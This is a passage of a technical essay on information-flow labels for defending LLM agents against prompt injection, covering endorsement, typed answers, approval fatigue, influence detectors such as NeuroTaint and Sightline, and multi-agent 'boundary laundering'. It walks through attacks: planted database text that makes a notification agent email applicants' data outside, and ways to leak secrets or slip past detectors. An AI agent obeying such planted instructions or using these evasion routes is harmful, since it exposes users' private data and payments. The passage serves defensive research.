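The agent can pay the invoice only if the system endorses some of the data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes endorsement as treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. Data endorsed to set the amount of one payment shouldn't also determine which tool the agent uses next. The equivalent for confidentiality is declassification, which releases selected secrets.

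### Certified procedures and robust declassification

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson built an integrity policy for businesses around the step of turning untrusted input into trusted data. Their model separates constrained data, such as account balances, from unconstrained data, such as what a clerk types. Only certified procedures may change constrained data. A procedure may accept unconstrained input only if a reviewer has certified that, for every possible input, it either produces valid constrained data or rejects the input. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it.

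The `lup` program in Fraser's LOMAC is a looser version of the same idea because it relies on the administrator to check the downloaded file.

Certification works well for dates and amounts because a reviewer can describe every valid input in advance, which nobody can do for an email in ordinary language. Agent designs therefore have to reduce such text to something code can check, or rely on somebody's judgement.

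In 2001, Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed robust declassification, which restricts who can influence the release of secret data. A system has this property if an attacker who tampers with its data learns no more secrets than one who only watches. Costa and colleagues point out that FIDES enforces a form of robust declassification when a developer uses the integrity policy without the confidentiality policy. The agent can then send private data to someone who isn't cleared to read it, but only when its context is trusted.

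In 2017, Ethan Cecchetti, Andrew Myers and Owen Arden proposed a matching condition for endorsement, under which a system should endorse data only if its supplier could have read it. Otherwise, a bidder in a sealed auction could submit a rival's hidden bid plus one dollar without seeing that bid, and the system would accept it as genuine.

### Yes-or-no answers

FIDES offers an exception based on how little an answer can contain. The software forces the quarantined model to answer in a fixed format and adds the type of the answer to its label. It orders types by how much information they can carry:

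bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string,

where a bool is a yes or no, an enum is a choice from a fixed list, and a string is free text. A yes-or-no answer about an email has the label (untrusted, bool), while a summary of the email has the label (untrusted, string). A policy can let the yes-or-no answer guide a consequential call without giving the summary the same power.

This makes it possible to complete the earlier task of creating a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting:

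1. The agent reads the emails into a variable.
2. The quarantined model answers whether anyone has asked for a meeting.
3. The main model opens that answer, which is a yes or a no.
4. If it is a yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a second variable.
5. The main model passes the second variable to the calendar tool without opening it.

The main model receives only a yes or no from the emails, which is too little to contain an instruction. Costa and colleagues consider such an answer unlikely to lead to a prompt injection. The sender still controls the answer and the event details, so the policy also has to accept untrusted arguments for the calendar tool.

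Small answers add up, however. If a plan branches on k yes-or-no answers, the untrusted text can select among as many as 2ᵏ plans. Ten answers allow

2¹⁰ = 1,024

plans. The label doesn't record this growth. When FIDES combines two labels, it takes the larger of the two types, and bool ⊔ bool = bool, so ten answers together have the same type as one. A developer who wanted to limit the total would have to count the answers separately.

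Counting bits is also a poor way to estimate harm. If the answer decides whether to pay an invoice, one bit is enough to lose the money. In an example from Costa and colleagues, the quarantined model chooses whether to schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward an email. An attacker who can steer that choice can make the agent forward mail. A bounded answer is safe if the user would accept the consequences of every possible answer, even if an attacker chose it.

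The FIDES evaluation excluded typed answers because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them, so its results don't show how much an attacker could do with a few bits. Garby and colleagues object that when a small value passes the check, an auditor looking at that run can't tell whether it was a harmless exception or an actual leak.

### Asking a person

A person can make an exception either by approving a tool call or by endorsing data. Approving a tool call lets that one call run without changing any labels. Endorsing data raises its label, so the agent can use it in later calls without asking again.

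Kolluri and colleagues illustrate the difference with an email that contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential call. If their agent, Prudentia, opens the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can complete the list after asking the user only once. Prudentia doesn't offer the same shortcut for secrets, because whether to disclose something depends heavily on the situation.

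On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 human decisions across all the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed 36.8. They completed similar shares of the tasks, 73.2% and 75.7% respectively. But these tests counted how often the agent would have to ask a person and assumed that the person would always answer correctly, although other evidence suggests that people often don't.

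The problem is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

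Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the prompts with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. Even so, figures from ordinary use suggest that people approve prompts too readily. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, although most of the commands are probably safe. But they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. That may be because plans are more often unsatisfactory, or because people pay more attention when questions are fewer and more meaningful.

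Reviewers of code seem to become less demanding in a similar way. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues could not measure the quality of the agents' code, though, so approvals may have risen because the code got better.

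In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Even a careful user may lack the information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py`, for instance, authorises whatever code is in that script without seeing it.

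Labels can reduce the number of questions the user has to answer, because the software has to ask only when a call fails its policy check. In Prudentia, the label check also determines when the user is asked, so an attacker's text can't suppress the question. But the attacker can still write the email that the user reads before endorsing it. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the user the data's label and origin in the prompt, since the attacker can't alter them, but they leave the design of such prompts to future work.

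One endorsement also carries more risk than one approval. If an attacker has added an eleventh item to the to-do list and the user overlooks it, the agent will treat that item as trusted. With separate approvals, the user would see the harmful call on its own, but may have stopped reading the prompts by then. One endorsement is probably better for a short document the user knows well, but for a long document from a stranger, it would be safer to endorse only the few values the task needs.

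### An endorse step in the program

Garby and colleagues make endorsement an explicit instruction in LLMbda, the small programming language they used to build their agent Randori. Every value in an LLMbda program has a label. In their examples, the label is a subset of {U, S}, where U means untrusted and S means secret. Endorsing an invoice labeled {U, S} removes the U and leaves {S}. The agent may then act on the invoice, but the checks that protect secrets still apply to its contents.

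For programs without this instruction, the researchers prove a form of noninterference, the property that untrusted input can't affect trusted output. Suppose someone runs a program twice and changes only the untrusted inputs. Language models are random, so the proof compares the probability distributions of the trusted outputs. If d₁ and d₂ are the probabilities that the two runs never finish, the distance between the distributions is at most

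(d₁ + d₂) / 2.

If both runs always finish, the distributions are identical, and the attacker's input has no effect on the trusted outputs.

Endorsement deliberately breaks this guarantee by letting untrusted data affect a trusted result. But the researchers prove that raising integrity leaves the corresponding guarantee for secrets intact, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. Their proofs are machine-checked and cover the interpreter that runs the agent. So a mistaken endorsement could make the agent pay the wrong person, but it would not disable the protection of secrets.

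An explicit `endorse` instruction is easy to audit, because a reviewer can search a program for it and see which values it marks as trusted, but it doesn't ensure that trusting them is wise. Randori's planning model places the instruction before reading any untrusted data, so an attacker can't influence where it goes. Yet both successful attacks on Randori used an endorsed file, because the program had accepted in advance whatever payment the file described.

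Endorsing less of the file would limit such attacks. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, describes a system called CXI that raises single values for single uses. Suppose an automated test fails and writes the name of the faulty file to a log that an attacker can influence. A model may read the log and propose a file path, but the path remains untrusted. Trusted code then puts the path into a standard form, checks it against the current state of the repository and, if it is valid, issues a "typed release" for one field of one tool call. If W stands for text an attacker can write, D for a typed release and X for a protected field such as the file path, the rule is

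W ↛ X unless W → D → X.

The release for the file path can't be used to choose the tool or mark the change as approved. CXI also requires separate authority to make the call at all, because text that can trigger a harmless-looking call a thousand times may still do damage. The system allows the log's text to appear in a comment as evidence, but treats it as untrusted again if another program that can take actions reads it.

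These checks resemble Clark and Wilson's certified procedures, but each result carries a narrower permission. In 400 test episodes with a coding agent, Santos-Grueiro counted 231 safely completed tasks and no case in which unauthorised text controlled a protected field or caused an unauthorised call. The guarantee depends on the code that validates each value. For the invoice, that code might accept an account number only if it belongs to a supplier the user has paid before, and an amount only if it is below a limit. Someone would still need to approve payments to new suppliers.

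### Signed sources

A digital signature can show that a document came from a particular company and that nobody has changed it since. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed API documentation, or code changes from an authenticated maintainer, could justify less restrictive labels. But it warns that authentication proves where content came from, not that the content is safe or correct, so authentication should not confer trust automatically.

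If the vendor's signing key is safe, a signature narrows a document's label, which is the set of possible writers described in the first section, from anyone to {vendor}. This identifies the source more precisely but doesn't endorse the document. Whether the vendor may influence a particular call is a separate decision. A user who wants to use the vendor's service might let the signed documentation determine how the agent formats its requests to that service, but not which bank account it pays.

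A signature covers everything in a document, including parts that the signer copied from someone else. If a colleague forwards a stranger's email, the mail system may correctly authenticate the colleague as the sender, but any instructions the stranger wrote are still in the message. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can also sign harmful changes with a genuine key. Signatures are useful for assigning initial labels, as long as the policy still limits what each signer's data may do.

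### More precise labels

Sometimes a label is lower than it needs to be. Suppose an agent has read an email from a colleague and another from an attacker, and the user asks for the budget in the colleague's email. The answer takes the label of the whole context, even though the attacker's email is irrelevant to the question. This doesn't justify endorsement, because the answer doesn't have to depend on the attacker's text.

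Siddiqui and colleagues handle this case by having the model generate the answer again from only the messages that influenced it, which here would be the user's question and the colleague's email. The second query doesn't include the attacker's text, so the low-water-mark rule still holds. Costa and colleagues call this permissive label propagation and report that the new answers are about as useful as the originals.

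The method is sound because it generates the answer again. If the software instead judged that the attacker's email had no influence and raised the label on the original answer, a wrong judgement would let the attacker's text through as trusted. A smaller gap remains, because the attacker's email is among the candidates when the messages are selected. The attacker might therefore influence which trusted messages the model receives the second time.

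*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which is meant to measure influence more closely by looking for copied text, changes of meaning and causal effects on an agent's decisions. In a benchmark of 400 scenarios, it detected flows from untrusted sources to sensitive actions substantially better than a baseline based on FIDES. Detecting more flows is useful for an audit, but to use such estimates to raise a label, a developer would need to know how often the software misses an influence, particularly when an attacker is trying to hide it.

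*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes graded labels as a direction for research. Each output would have a set of "soft" labels, each estimating how much information the output contains about one of the inputs. This is meant to address label explosion, in which every output ends up with every source's labels, so the labels can no longer be used to tell outputs apart. With graded labels, an agent that has glanced at a web page wouldn't necessarily lose as much authority as one that has followed the page's instructions.

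A system with graded labels would lose the simple guarantee that an untrusted input can't authorise a call. Its policy would need a threshold, and an attacker could try to stay below it. The amount of information is also a poor measure of danger. A long summary of a stranger's page may contain a lot of information and do no harm in the body of a message, while a single bit, such as a yes-or-no answer, can decide whether a payment goes ahead.

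Repeated processing makes this worse. If each summary halved an influence score, seven summaries would bring the score below 1%, even though a short instruction could survive all of them. Biba's theorem about transfer paths would no longer apply. Graded labels could still help a person decide which warnings to examine first, and a strict label could still control the calls.

Kravchenko and colleagues' system marks the trust level of an unlabeled tool result as "unknown", which it doesn't place between trusted and suspicious. Any call that passes the check while labels are missing would also pass once someone filled them in. A developer can therefore add labels gradually without allowing calls that the complete labels would forbid.

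### Keeping the attacker out of the decision

Every method of endorsement lets some untrusted data affect a trusted action. The low-water-mark rule remains meaningful only if the untrusted data doesn't determine whether it is endorsed, so a model that has read a suspicious email can't also endorse it.

The condition needs some care, since even a certified procedure looks at its input before accepting or rejecting it. Let q be the trusted information, including the user's request and the policies, and let A(q) be the set of values that the system will accept for a particular use. A value v taken from untrusted text may become trusted for that use only if

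v ∈ A(q).

The untrusted text can supply v, but it must not change the set A(q), the code that tests v, or how v is then used. An attacker can then choose any value in the set but can't add to it. A person's judgement meets this condition only partly, because an email can persuade its reader to accept something they would otherwise have refused.

Under this condition, labels along a path rise only at endorsements that the attacker didn't authorise, and Biba's theorem still holds between those points. The remaining risk depends on the worst value in A(q). If a program endorses any payment described in a file, an attacker who replaces the file can choose both the recipient and the amount. If it endorses only payments below £500 to known suppliers, the attacker can at worst cause one such payment that the user didn't want, as long as the agent pays only once.

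## Which influences does label tracking miss?

Endorsement deliberately lets untrusted data affect an action, but untrusted data can also affect actions unintentionally because label tracking misses some kinds of influence. Researchers judge how much a system misses by comparing it with noninterference, the requirement that changing untrusted inputs can't change trusted outputs. For confidentiality, the requirement is that changing secret inputs can't change public outputs.

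### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

An agent violates noninterference however the influence travels, whether the agent copies a stranger's words into a trusted file or picks a different tool because of how many emails the stranger sent.

Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property for FIDES, called explicit secrecy. Take the sequence of tool calls that an agent made in one run, and let g be the function that applies those calls to the stored data. Write d₁ ≈ d₂ if two states of the data agree on everything public. Explicit secrecy requires that

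if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂).

So once the path is fixed, different secrets must leave the same public data behind. The condition never compares one path with another.

Suppose an agent has two public price lists and reads a secret budget. It posts the first list if the budget is above £1 million and the second if it isn't. Either way, the agent only copies public text to a public place, so explicit secrecy holds. But anyone who sees the post can tell whether the budget is above £1 million, so noninterference fails. Explicit secrecy covers data that moves directly from one place to another, while noninterference also covers implicit flows, like the choice between the two lists.

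Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive for an agent. To guarantee it, they would have to forbid nearly every call that might write public data after any call that might have read a secret. After opening one private email, an assistant could no longer post an announcement that the user had dictated word for word. Like the designers of TaintDroid, an earlier privacy monitor for Android phones, they accept that someone watching the sequence of tool calls may learn a limited amount about secret data.

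Their theorem covers only confidentiality. It leaves out what an observer could learn from timing or the size of network packets, and it assumes the model is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same context. Deployed models' outputs are usually partly random, so a full guarantee would have to account for how likely each outcome is.

For integrity, FIDES catches many implicit flows anyway, because each tool call takes the label of the whole context. If the model has read a stranger's email, its next call is untrusted whether the email dictated that call or only influenced it. FIDES misses the influence of data that affects the model without lowering the context's label. In the earlier Slack task, FIDES hid every message, but the model could still count them to find the channel with the fewest. Anyone able to post in that channel could have sent enough messages to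 make the agent add Alice to a different one, and the call would still have been trusted. Hiding the lists as well would prevent this, but then the main model couldn't count the messages.

### The branch not taken

CaMeL's interpreter can track implicit flows in its strict mode, by giving whatever happens inside a branch the label of the branch's condition. But some influence comes from a branch that the program skips. Garby and colleagues trace the classic example to J. S. Fenton in 1974 and to Dorothy Denning, who rewrote it as ordinary program code in 1976. A version for integrity starts with `u`, a yes-or-no answer taken from a stranger's email:

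```
t = True
r = True
if u: t = False
if t: r = False
```

The variables `t` and `r` start out trusted.

| Line | If `u` is true | If `u` is false |
|---|---|---|
| `if u: t = False` | Runs; `t` becomes false and untrusted | Skipped; `t` stays true and trusted |
| `if t: r = False` | Skipped; `r` stays true and trusted | Runs; `r` becomes false and stays trusted |

Either way, `r` ends up equal to `u` but with a trusted label. When `u` is true, `r` keeps its value because the program skips an assignment, and software that monitors only a single run can't label the skipped assignment.

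Garby and colleagues, who built a rival system, found this gap in CaMeL's interpreter, which raises a variable's label only on the branch it takes. They demonstrate it with a secret, but the interpreter would presumably lose track of an untrusted source in the same way. They also found a simpler fault, in which inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text made the value trusted. They report that CaMeL's designers describe a formal treatment as a "crucial direction" for further work.

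An attacker who controls only an email can't write the program, so the planning model would have to produce code of this shape on its own. That makes the gap harder to exploit, but it also means CaMeL's safety depends partly on which programs the model writes.

The usual remedy is to stop the run. LLMbda, the language that Garby and colleagues designed, follows a 2009 rule by Thomas Austin and Cormac Flanagan. The rule stops a run when a branch that depends on restricted data would change anything that still has an unrestricted label. In the table, the run in which `u` is true would stop at the first assignment to `t`.

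LLMbda also applies the rule to conversations with a model, since a conversation stores information much as a variable does. In one example, a program sends the model a message that x is false. If a secret is true, the program then sends a second message that x is true. Either way, it finally requests the value of x. The interpreter blocks the second message because the conversation still has a public label.

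Stopping the run also gives something away, because an observer can see whether the program finished. One such bit is seldom serious, and most tracking systems tolerate it. In CaMeL, however, the interpreter runs inside an ordinary retry loop that doesn't track labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, and the loop allows another attempt with a fresh start. Twenty yes-or-no results are enough to pick out one account balance from

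2²⁰ = 1,048,576

possibilities. CaMeL's designers knew that error messages pass from one attempt to the next and censor them to limit the damage, but Garby and colleagues point out that this comes with no formal guarantee. Their own agent, Randori, does its retrying on simulated data, where there are no secrets to leak.

### What LLMbda's theorem concedes

The noninterference theorem for LLMbda, described in the previous section, also covers implicit flows such as the skipped assignment. The paper qualifies this guarantee as "probabilistic" and "termination-insensitive".

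The theorem is probabilistic because it compares the probabilities of the trusted results, not the results of single runs. Suppose an agent behaves as follows after reading one of two emails from a stranger.

| | Pays the bill | Doesn't pay | Doesn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email A | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Email B | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The theorem allows this difference because the unfinished runs could have ended so that both emails led to payment 60% of the time and no payment 40% of the time. In general, it allows a pair of results if the larger figures from each of the first two columns add up to no more than 100%. Here the total is 60% + 40% = 100%. If email B had led to payment 40% of the time and no payment 50% of the time, the total would be 60% + 50% = 110%, which the theorem rules out.

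"Termination-insensitive" means an untrusted input may affect whether the program finishes. If a policy check stops the program, it counts as unfinished, so an attacker can still keep the agent from completing its task. The guarantee is also weaker for agents that are stopped often. In the table, the attacker can shift the chance of payment by 10 percentage points. This is the average share of unfinished runs and the most the bound in the previous section allows.

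Garby and colleagues wrote their machine-checked proofs in Lean. The proofs apply to all programs in LLMbda, including code that a model writes during the run, and hold regardless of how the parser handles a hostile response. A further theorem shows that the results of the executable interpreter follow the distribution described by the theory if the model's responses to a given conversation follow a fixed probability distribution. The proof does not cover the network request that fetches each response.

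Label tracking can also miss influences from real tools and data sources. The theorem treats everything an agent can read as part of the program, and the researchers wrote the AgentDojo bank's eleven tools in LLMbda for their tests. A developer connecting the agent to a real bank would have to label the bank's data correctly and put a check before every dangerous action.

### Failures outside the theorems

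A proof about labels takes the initial labels as given. If a company labels its internal wiki trusted and a contractor pastes a stranger's instructions into it, the software will treat those instructions as trusted, even if it tracks every label correctly. Cai and colleagues, who built the NeuroTaint system mentioned in the previous section, included ten cases of this kind in TaintBench, their test suite for tracing influence in agents. In each case, the system had either trusted the source or left it unlabeled. A detector that they based on FIDES found the influence in only one of the ten.

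That detector reads the log of a finished run and looks for a path from a labeled source to a sensitive tool. Unlike the FIDES agent, it doesn't block anything. It raised no alarms, true or false, in four of the suite's twenty agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. It may not have recognised the tools in those frameworks. Its score is weak evidence of how many attacks FIDES would stop, but the ten cases still show how completely tracking depends on the first label.

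Sometimes the label is correct but no policy uses it. FIDES treats a reply to the user as harmless, so it needs to check only tool calls. Suppose the user asks whether a supplier has changed its bank details, and the agent says yes, based on an attacker's email. The software correctly labels the answer untrusted but doesn't block it, because the agent hasn't made a forbidden call. If the user then tells the agent to pay the new account, the attacker's account number arrives in a trusted message, without its untrusted label. Costa and colleagues note that a developer can check replies as well. But blocking every answer based on outside email would make the assistant nearly useless, and a warning helps only if the user heeds it.

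Labels on an agent's saved notes can also disappear between sessions. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, an agent saves a confidential financial forecast on the first day. On the fourth day, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the note and copies its figures into the report. If the software kept labels only during the first session, the retrieved note has no label marking it as confidential.

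Like MemLineage, NeuroTaint stores the label with the note, but it also saves its record of where the data came from. In 30 cases where influence crossed from one session or agent to another, NeuroTaint detected it in 28 and the detector based on FIDES in 5.

### Estimating influence

The low-water-mark rule assumes that everything in a model's context influenced its output. NeuroTaint tries to find out what did. It examines the log after a run, and for each sensitive tool call it looks for signs of each untrusted source that could have reached the call:

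1. It adds a unique random string to what a source returns and checks whether the string turns up in the call.
2. It looks for shared wording.
3. It compares meanings by turning both texts into lists of numbers that are similar for similar sentences. It also does this for separate passages of a long source, in case the attacker's text is a small part of it.
4. If these tests find nothing, it shows a language model the agent's history with the source replaced by neutral text, and asks whether the agent would still have made the call.

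The last step checks for implicit flows, such as a web page that persuades the agent to use a different tool even though nothing from the page appears in the tool's arguments. The step's confidence score is the model's own rating of its answer.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on the 400 TaintBench scenarios, half of which they designed so that a source influences a sensitive call. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent and took the majority result. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 influences and raised 16 false alarms. Ten of its 13 misses involved text whose meaning survived only indirectly, for instance after several paraphrases, and the other three were implicit flows. The false alarms included all 14 scenarios in which the call was about the same subject as the untrusted source but was not influenced by it.

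The NeuroTaint researchers wrote both the scenarios and the detector, and they labeled each scenario by what they intended to happen, so their results with better agents are harder to interpret. With Claude Opus 4.6, the detection rate fell from 93.5% to 54.7%, but the agent may have ignored many of the planted instructions, leaving no influence to detect.

An attacker might also be able to exploit NeuroTaint's last test, because it replaces only one source at a time. If two emails contain the same instruction, the agent would still obey it after losing either one, so the test could miss the influence of both. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that removing single inputs fails in this way whenever the remaining copies have the same effect. The paper also measures the effect of adding two more copies of a value to each prompt. A method that removes one input at a time ranked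 the value above an irrelevant one in over 92% of comparisons before the copies were added, but in only between 54% and 69% afterwards, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%.

Xu and colleagues instead use a tool called Sightline to measure attention inside the model. Attention is the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier word when it produces the next one. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, information can move from one position in the text to another only through attention. They prove that if no chain of attention leads from an input to the output, a very small change to the input has no effect on the output.

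A model can pay close attention to an input without using it, so Sightline trains a simple statistical model on labeled examples to learn which patterns of attention indicate real use. For Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, the statistical model uses 3,456 measurements per input. Sightline requires one extra pass through the language model, which took between 0.12 and 0.20 seconds in the researchers' tests.

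Each input gets a score, and inputs below a threshold lose their labels. To set the threshold, the researchers scored about 1,000 inputs known to have influenced an output, one from each group of related code repositories. They ranked the scores and, for a target miss rate of 1%, put the threshold at about the tenth-lowest. If new cases resemble the old ones, at most 1% of real influences should fall below the threshold on average.

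The tests of Sightline used four small open models and prompts from 2,103 groups of open-source repositories that were not used in training. Three large language models supplied the reference answers by majority vote, and another language model made up most of the values in the prompts. At the 1% setting, Sightline removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model, and missed about 1% of the real influences.

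Xu and colleagues then replayed AgentDojo attacks on an agent running Qwen3-8B, this time with a target miss rate of 5%. Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of the real influences. Combined with a policy like that of FIDES, it let through none of the 34 tool calls that carried out an attack. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If 8% of such calls got through in the long run, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of 34 independent calls would. The attacks also came from a standard benchmark, so they weren't designed to get past Sightline.

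An attacker might well be able to influence a model's output in ways that label tracking misses. Xu and colleagues prove that an input can determine a model's output while receiving almost no attention. In their example, the input receives about two billionths of the total attention, yet changing it flips the answer. They compare this to the branch not taken, since in both cases a record of one run doesn't show what would have happened with a different input. They found no such case in their data, but that data came from ordinary programs. The 1% figure is an average over cases like those used to set the threshold, and an attacker can choose very different ones.

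Developers of commercial models don't reveal the attention weights, so Sightline can run an open model on the same text instead. In tests with open models standing in for closed ones, it was about as accurate. But the theorem about attention then applies to the open model, not to the model that produced the output.

Errors also add up along a path. Biba's theorem covers paths of any length because the label is right at every step. If a tool with a 1% miss rate has to recognise the same influence at each of 50 steps, and its errors are independent, the chance that the label is lost somewhere is

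1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

Estimates of influence are much safer for adding labels than for removing them. If a tool like NeuroTaint wrongly reports that an attacker's email influenced a saved note, the agent may be unable to use the note, but if a tool like Sightline wrongly clears the email, the attacker's text becomes trusted.

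## Does protecting each agent protect the whole chain?

Labels can also go missing even when every agent tracks them correctly, because one agent's output can become another agent's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a group of agents generally isn't safe even if each of them runs CaMeL. They built an extension, multi-CaMeL, that keeps the labels when work passes from one agent to another.

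### A tree of agents

In the systems studied, a parent agent calls child agents as if they were tools. The user deals only with the top agent, the coordinator, which splits the request into parts and gives each to a specialised agent. Each agent may have its own tools and children, so the agents form a tree. Every agent below the coordinator has exactly one parent, treats whatever that parent writes as its user's request, and returns its answer to the parent as an ordinary tool result.

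CaMeL therefore treats the same text differently depending on whether a parent or a child agent sends it. The parent's planning model never reads the child's answer, because it arrives as a tool result, but the child's planning model reads and follows the parent's request, because it arrives as the user's words.

### Boundary laundering

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system from a coordinator, a database agent, and a notification agent that could send email and Slack messages. All three ran CaMeL on GPT-5.2 with no policies. The user asked the system to send a summary of all the job applicants' information to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the same information to an outside address. In simplified form, the coordinator's planning model wrote this program:

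```
info    = database_agent("Retrieve the complete applicant information")
summary = ask("Summarise this", info, Text)
notification_agent("Send this summary to Julie on Slack: " + summary)
```

The first two lines are safe. The database agent keeps the records in a variable, so the planted text never reaches its planning model. The coordinator keeps the database agent's summary in another variable, and its interpreter labels that summary untrusted. The third line joins the summary to the instruction for the notification agent. That agent's software treats the whole string as its user's request, so the planted text reaches its planning model along with the coordinator's words.

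The coordinator and the database agent followed the same plans as without the attack, but the notification agent's program gained an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, in which untrusted data becomes trusted because the next agent receives it as its user's instruction.

| Text | Agent that keeps the label | Label |
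|---|---|---|
| Database agent's answer | Coordinator | untrusted |
| Summary of the answer | Coordinator | untrusted |
| Instruction containing the summary | Coordinator | untrusted |
| The same instruction | Notification agent | trusted |

A policy in the notification agent against sending private data to outsiders would probably still have allowed the email. The agent's planning model had copied the applicants' details into its program as ordinary text, and CaMeL treats text that a planning model writes as readable by anyone.

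### The step of Biba's proof that fails

The attack follows an information transfer path of the kind that Biba's theorem covers. Let o₁ be the database record, o₂ the database agent's answer, o₃ the instruction to the notification agent and o₄ the email. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the parts of the three agents that read each of these and write the next. The proof needs every link in

i(o₄) ≤ i(s₃) ≤ i(o₃) ≤ i(s₂) ≤ i(o₂) ≤ i(s₁) ≤ i(o₁).

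Starting from the right, the links hold as far as o₃, which the coordinator's interpreter labels untrusted because it contains the summary. The next link, i(s₃) ≤ i(o₃), depends on the reading rule, under which a subject that reads an untrusted object becomes untrusted. But the notification agent's planning model remains trusted after reading o₃, so the link fails and nothing limits the email's label.

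By its own records, the notification agent broke no rule, because those records list o₃ as trusted. The MITRE report defines the integrity level as a single function on all the subjects and objects in a system, whereas each of these agents keeps its own labels. Write p(o) for the label of o in the parent's records and c(o) for its label in the child's. Biba's proof carries over from parent to child only if

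c(o) ≤ p(o)

for everything the child receives. Separate CaMeL agents have no rule that ensures this. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, states a similar condition in general terms, that protection depends on whether sources and restrictions remain identifiable at each boundary.

Biba's invocation rule would also have blocked the call. It forbids an untrusted subject from invoking a trusted one, and the line in the coordinator's program that builds the instruction is untrusted because it uses the summary.

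### Why individual protection almost never composes

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove a general result about control-flow integrity. In ordinary software, control-flow integrity means that a program can follow only the paths a policy set in advance. For agents, they define a control-flow plan as a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tool calls happen and in what order, given the tools' results. An agent has control-flow integrity if it always follows a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information, such as the descriptions of its tools.

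The same definition of control-flow integrity applies to a whole system, where the user's request is the one the person gave to the coordinator. A parent agent's message to a child counts as the user's request for the child, but not for the system. Every agent can therefore have control-flow integrity by its own standard while the system lacks it.

The proof assumes that the agents are flexible enough to be useful:

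- For any agent and any of its tools, some request makes the agent call the tool and return the result.
- For any agent, any two of its tools and any input to the first, some request makes the agent call the first tool with that input and then call the second with arguments that depend on the result. The two tools may be the same one, and a child agent counts as a tool.

Under this assumption, any system with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent in it has that property.

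Suppose an agent A has such a tool. The tree contains another agent, so A has a child or a parent. If A has a child, some request makes A call the tool and then give the child an instruction that depends on the result. The child's plan then depends on untrusted data.

If A has a parent, some request makes the parent ask A for the tool's result and then call A again with an instruction that depends on the first answer. A's second plan then depends on untrusted data. Even a coordinator with a single database agent is therefore exposed. A user might ask it to find an applicant's referee and then look up everything the company has on that person. The coordinator would receive the planted text in the database agent's first answer and send it back to that agent as an instruction.

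The proof infers a violation whenever an instruction depends on untrusted data. This inference fails if the instruction depends only on a yes or a no, because the data then just selects one of two instructions fixed in advance, which the definition allows. It holds when the instruction contains free text, because the child's planning model may then write a program that no trusted source determined. The proof also shows only that some request exposes the system. A system would avoid the problem if its users never made requests that feed one agent's results into another's instructions, but it would be hard to restrict users in this way.

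### A case where individual protection was enough

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a similar system of three agents. Four of the five models tested were vulnerable. The attack depends on planted text making the database agent run an extra query for private data. Planted text can't do this to a database agent that runs CaMeL, because the agent's planning model writes the queries before the text arrives.

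Peters-Gill and colleagues rebuilt this system with CaMeL in every agent. The attack failed in all five trials, and the agents still answered every ordinary question correctly. Five trials is a very small sample, since an attack that worked 45% of the time would still fail all five about 5% of the time. CaMeL's design is a better reason than these trials to expect the attack to fail.

In the job-applicant example, the user's own request moved the private data, along with the planted text, to an agent that could send email, so the attacker didn't need to change what the database agent did. Protecting each agent separately stops attacks that have to hijack an agent through its tool results, but not attacks that reach the agent through its instructions.

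### Separate channels for instructions and data

Multi-CaMeL splits what a parent sends to a child into two arguments. For the applicants' summary, the coordinator's program becomes:

```
info    = database_agent(
              message="Retrieve the complete applicant information",
              variables={})
summary = ask("Summarise this", info, Text)
notification_agent(
              message="Send the provided summary to Julie on Slack",
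              variables={"summary": summary})
```

The child's planning model reads the `message`. It can refer to the entries in `variables` by name but can't see what they contain, so it writes:

```
text = get_variable("summary")
send_slack_message(recipient="Julie", message=text)
```

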